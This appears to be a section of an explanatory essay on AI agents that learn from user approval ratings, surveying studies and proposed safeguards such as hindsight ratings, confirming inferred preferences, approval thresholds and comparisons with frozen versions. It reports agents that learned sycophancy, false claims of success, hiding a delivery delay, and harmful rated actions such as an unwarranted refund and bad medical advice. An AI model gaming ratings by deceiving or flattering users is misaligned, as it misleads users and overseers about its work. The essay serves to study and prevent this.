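The GPT-4o update is strong evidence that a sycophantic model can do well in tests based on approval and reach hundreds of millions of people. It is weaker evidence that the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused the sycophancy, and OpenAI didn't report that the model had learned to hide errors or make false claims to win ratings. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the rewards clearly caused deception, but the researchers chose settings where deception would be rewarded. Real users might reward little more than warmth, or they might reward an agent for falsely saying it has finished a task whenever they can't check the work.

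A company could test this by training two copies of a model that differ only in whether they are rewarded for users' thumbs ratings, then giving both copies tasks that fail in ways the user can't see. Han and colleagues did the first part of this experiment at Meta, using hearts instead of thumbs, and got a more cheerful chatbot that said goodbye too often. But a model has few failures to hide in a friendly chat, and many more when it works as an agent that books travel or edits code.

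## How can the agent's learning be checked and corrected?

A traveller whose assistant falsely reports a successful booking may give it a thumbs-up that evening and a thumbs-down at the check-in desk. Only the second rating reflects what the assistant did, so developers can get a better signal by asking for ratings later, once the user has seen the result. They can also add safeguards when the agent draws an inference, when it chooses what to offer, when training turns reactions into a reward, and after the agent has changed. Each safeguard has a drawback, usually that it takes up the user's time or slows learning.

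### Rating the outcome instead of the conversation

Waiting for real outcomes is slow. If Cursor kept to its five-hour cycle, a rating that arrived a week after a suggestion would describe a version of Composer about 34 releases old. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the wait with a method called hindsight simulation. A simulated customer talks to a shopping chatbot and decides what to buy. A language model then predicts the result, such as whether the television has the resolution the customer needed, and the evaluator rates the conversation only after seeing that prediction.

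Rating answers after simulating their outcome works because a chatbot can raise a customer's hopes without changing what the product does. Suppose a customer needs an 8K television and the shop has none. An honest answer gets 3 out of 5, and she leaves without buying. A false claim gets 5 at first, but 1 once she knows the truth. If the simulation wrongly shows one bad purchase in five as a success, the false claim averages 1.8 (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5), still below 3. In this example, lying gets a higher average rating than honesty only if the simulation shows more than half of bad purchases as successes.

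The researchers trained small Llama models on 10,000 comparisons per task, with a larger Llama model playing the customers. When training used immediate ratings, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose while their real benefit fell below zero. They then had 200 people each shop with one of two trained chatbots.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
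| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

True utility is −1 for a purchase that fails the requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on the price. The regret rate is based on whether buyers chose to keep or return the product. The first row shows the kind of rating most products collect, which did not distinguish the two chatbots.

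People who bought nothing received no further information, so this kind of hindsight would not reveal that a chatbot wrongly talks customers out of a purchase, as some of the booking agents trained by Williams and colleagues did. The shopping task also had a clear requirement and a quick result, whereas the effects of leaving a director off an email may take months to appear and involve several people. Liang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of consequences need more elaborate simulations. The agent may also have already changed the user's preferences by the time the user gives a later rating.

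### Showing the user what the agent has inferred

CineAssist, a video-editing system built by He and colleagues, applies a learned preference only after the creator confirms it. Confirmation covers only the current task, and the creator's later edits take precedence. Each piece of guidance stays linked to the preference behind it, so the creator can trace its source.

The email assistant could show the project manager a note like this: "Leave the director off routine client updates. This is based on two deletions, on June 3 and June 5. It doesn't apply to changes of price or date. Ask again in October." She can see that two deletions are weak evidence, and she can correct the scope without rejecting the whole note.

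*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 about the permissions they give to agents. It recommends that tools distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting an entire approach, and that they avoid treating repeated approvals as stable preferences. When the manager deletes the director's name from an email, the assistant could ask whether the change applies to "just this email", "routine updates" or "all client email", with "just this email" selected by default. If that scope is too narrow, she has to delete the name a few more times, whereas if it is too broad, the director may miss a price change.

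An expiry date limits how long a wrong or outdated note can last. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that the manager's wishes about the director change. A note that is right today is still right after $t$ months with probability $0.95^t$, which drops below 80% in the fifth month. To keep this probability above 80%, the assistant should ask again every four months. With 50 such notes, it would ask 150 questions a year, or about three a week. A designer might set short expiry dates for notes that could do harm and much longer ones for harmless notes, such as a preference for "Hi".

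When a note expires, the assistant should treat it as a guess and ask about it at the next relevant task. Accepting a draft shouldn't renew the note automatically, because a manager who overlooks the missing name would then renew it indefinitely. If the assistant deletes the note but keeps the two edited drafts, it may draw the same conclusion from them again. If a developer has already trained a model on those drafts, deleting the note doesn't change the model's weights.

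### Will users read the requests?

Confirmation helps only if the user pays attention, and attention tends to fade. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Reviewers whose approval rate rose more also tended to cut their comments more.

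The agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality directly, so they call habituation the most consistent explanation but don't claim to have proved it. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, which suggests the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

Too many approval requests can lead people to stop reviewing them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents that work with users' files and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to confirm "recipient preference updated" would have the same problem, because it doesn't show the manager whose name will disappear from which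 emails.

Suppose 80% of the assistant's proposed notes are right, and the manager confirms 95% of the right ones. If she reads carefully and confirms only 10% of the wrong ones, 97% of the confirmed notes are right. If she skims and confirms 70% of the wrong ones, 84% are right, only slightly better than the original 80%. The assistant may then do more harm than if it had never asked, because it now treats its guesses as goals she has stated.

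It might help if agents asked for confirmation during a task. Most ask only at the end, according to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which proposes a way to schedule earlier checks. Salerno and colleagues report that that paper's 48 participants preferred these intermediate checks. They also cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that people wrote in advance blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the review to a model. A confirmed preference is also a rule set in advance, so the manager may still need to see the recipients of an important email before it goes out.

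### Offering what the agent has stopped offering

Asking the user to confirm a note can correct it, but an agent that has stopped using a style may have no note to show her. In the earlier two-style example, the agent had settled on style A, which the user accepts 70% of the time, although she would accept style B 80% of the time. If the agent offers B in 5% of drafts, it needs about 400 drafts to collect 20 new reactions to B, which takes eight working weeks at ten drafts a day.

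Those 20 reactions are weak evidence of the user's acceptance rate for B. Suppose the agent starts out believing that the rate is either 80% or 70%, with equal probability. If 16 of the reactions are acceptances, the number expected at 80%, the agent should raise its probability for 80% only to 63%. One direct answer, as reliable as the one in the earlier example, would raise it from 50% to 95%.

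Occasional trials lead to few extra rejections. The number of extra rejections depends on how many trials the agent runs, not on how far apart they are. If there are already signs of a mistake, the agent could therefore offer B in half of the next 40 drafts and get the same evidence ten times sooner than by offering it in 5% of drafts. A steady 5% is more useful for noticing unexpected changes.

Asking has a different weakness, because an agent may stop asking when its notes state a preference confidently, as in the tests by Liang and colleagues. Scheduled questions avoid this because the agent asks them however confident it is. Some users also can't answer until they have seen the alternative, like the shopper who has never heard of lug depth. An assistant that drafts emails, for example, can show the manager two versions of the same email side by side. This takes a little more of the manager's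 time, but it avoids comparing an easy email on Monday with a difficult one on Friday.

### Using approval only above a standard

Better evidence doesn't help much if training rewards the wrong thing. Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye too often when it was trained on a weighted mix of rewards that included users' heart reactions. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only if a response already scores highly for helpfulness, but they haven't tested this.

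Suppose the assistant writes two drafts of a message to a client whose delivery will be late. The weighted sum in this table gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and approval 0.3.

| Draft | Helpfulness | Approval | Weighted sum | Helpfulness of at least 0.7? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the delay | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.62 | Yes |
| Leaves out the delay | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.69 | No |

The weighted sum selects the draft that hides the delay, because its higher approval makes up for its lower helpfulness. With a minimum helpfulness of 0.7, only the honest draft qualifies. If the assistant also wrote a warmer draft that explains the delay, with a helpfulness of 0.78 and an approval of 0.4, both honest drafts would qualify and the warmer one would rank first because its approval is higher.

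Hearts are a poor guide to what the standard should protect. Han and colleagues found that their model for predicting hearts sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, and that filtering its training data barely helped. The model also seemed bad at telling factual answers from false ones.

The standard has drawbacks. Helpfulness above 0.7 doesn't affect the choice, so a draft that scores 0.71 and pleases the manager would beat one that scores 0.95 and doesn't. A weighted sum with a small weight on approval might lose less helpfulness. One remedy is to consider only drafts within, say, 0.03 of the most helpful one. The developer also has to decide what happens when no draft qualifies, and asking the user is often sensible. The helpfulness score must also reflect the problem. If the scoring model has no information about the delay, both drafts may pass, and choosing by approval will again favor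 the one that hides it. The filters in the experiments by Williams and colleagues had a similar weakness.

### Comparing the agent with an earlier version

A developer can keep a frozen copy of the agent, including its old notes, and compare it with the current version on the same tasks. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison using seven models and 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case included a record of earlier actions and the ratings they had received. No model gave an unsafe answer without the record, but in more than 60% of cases with it, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose actions that had earned good ratings but harmed the user or the company. In one case, a medical assistant told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply.

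The researchers wrote these records themselves, so the 60% is weak evidence of how often ordinary use produces such failures. But the model and the question stayed the same, so the record was clearly the cause. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also compares models with and without a memory of highly rated interactions. *MemEvoBench* (2026) also tests repeated use over three rounds, in which the agent's own answers enter its memory and a simulated user gives biased feedback.

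How often a developer runs the comparison also matters. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. It behaved steadily until round 60, when its safety collapsed, so a single check at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to associate refunds with good ratings.

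A small test can miss rare misbehaviour. If the tuned agent misbehaves on one task in 50, a random sample of 100 tasks has a 13% chance of containing no example. Running both versions also doubles the computation needed for the tested tasks, and an agent that sends email has to be tested on a safe copy of the inbox.

Comparing the agent with a frozen earlier version can't reveal faults that both share. If both flatter the manager equally, the comparison shows no change. It also doesn't show whether a difference is good, since an agent that has correctly learned to write shorter emails will also differ from its earlier version. Someone has to judge the differences, and a judge who just picks whichever answer is more pleasing would repeat the weakness of OpenAI's A/B tests.

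### Comparing inferences with the user's own answers

The developer can also ask users what they want and compare their answers with the agent's notes. Users should answer before they see the note, and the question shouldn't suggest an answer. "Who should get a copy of routine client updates?" is a better test than "You don't want the director copied, right?" Checking ten notes chosen at random would take the manager a few minutes and give a rough idea of how many are wrong.

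The two audits catch different problems:

| What happened | Does the agent differ from its frozen version? | Do its notes match the user's answers? |
|---|---|---|
| It correctly learned that she likes short emails | Yes | Yes |
| It wrongly concluded that she never wants the director copied | Yes | No |
| She changed her mind and it didn't notice | No | No |
| Its brisk drafts gave her a taste for short emails | Yes | Yes |

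Both tests give the same result whether the agent has learned a user's preferences or changed them. An answer from before she started using the assistant would show that her taste had changed, but not why. To find the cause, the developer could give a randomly chosen group of users the frozen version for several months and compare how the two groups' stated preferences change. Users with the frozen version would miss any real improvements during that time. Penalizing the agent for changing users' preferences requires a similar baseline.

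Asking also assumes that the user already has a preference. *ACCORD* (2026) tests agents on 200 shopping and travel tasks in which simulated users don't state all their wishes at the start. The users withhold some preferences until the agent asks, and some preferences are flexible. Others are impossible to satisfy, so the agent has to negotiate an alternative. A fourth kind forms only when the agent mentions something relevant, such as the carbon-fibre plate in a running shoe.

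The best model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied every preference in at most 29% of the shopping tasks and 21% of the travel tasks. In the shopping tasks, the models scored between 0.71 and 0.84 out of 1 on withheld preferences, but between 0.09 and 0.30 on those that formed during the conversation. Telling the models to state before each step whether they were uncertain made no consistent difference.

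Newer models have since overtaken all five tested, and they may do better. The benchmark also covers only changes within a single task, so it can't be used to test whether an agent's notes become outdated over months. A developer could still use it to compare a tuned agent with its frozen version. An agent that has become too sure of a user's taste might show her fewer alternatives, which should lower its score on preferences that form during the conversation.
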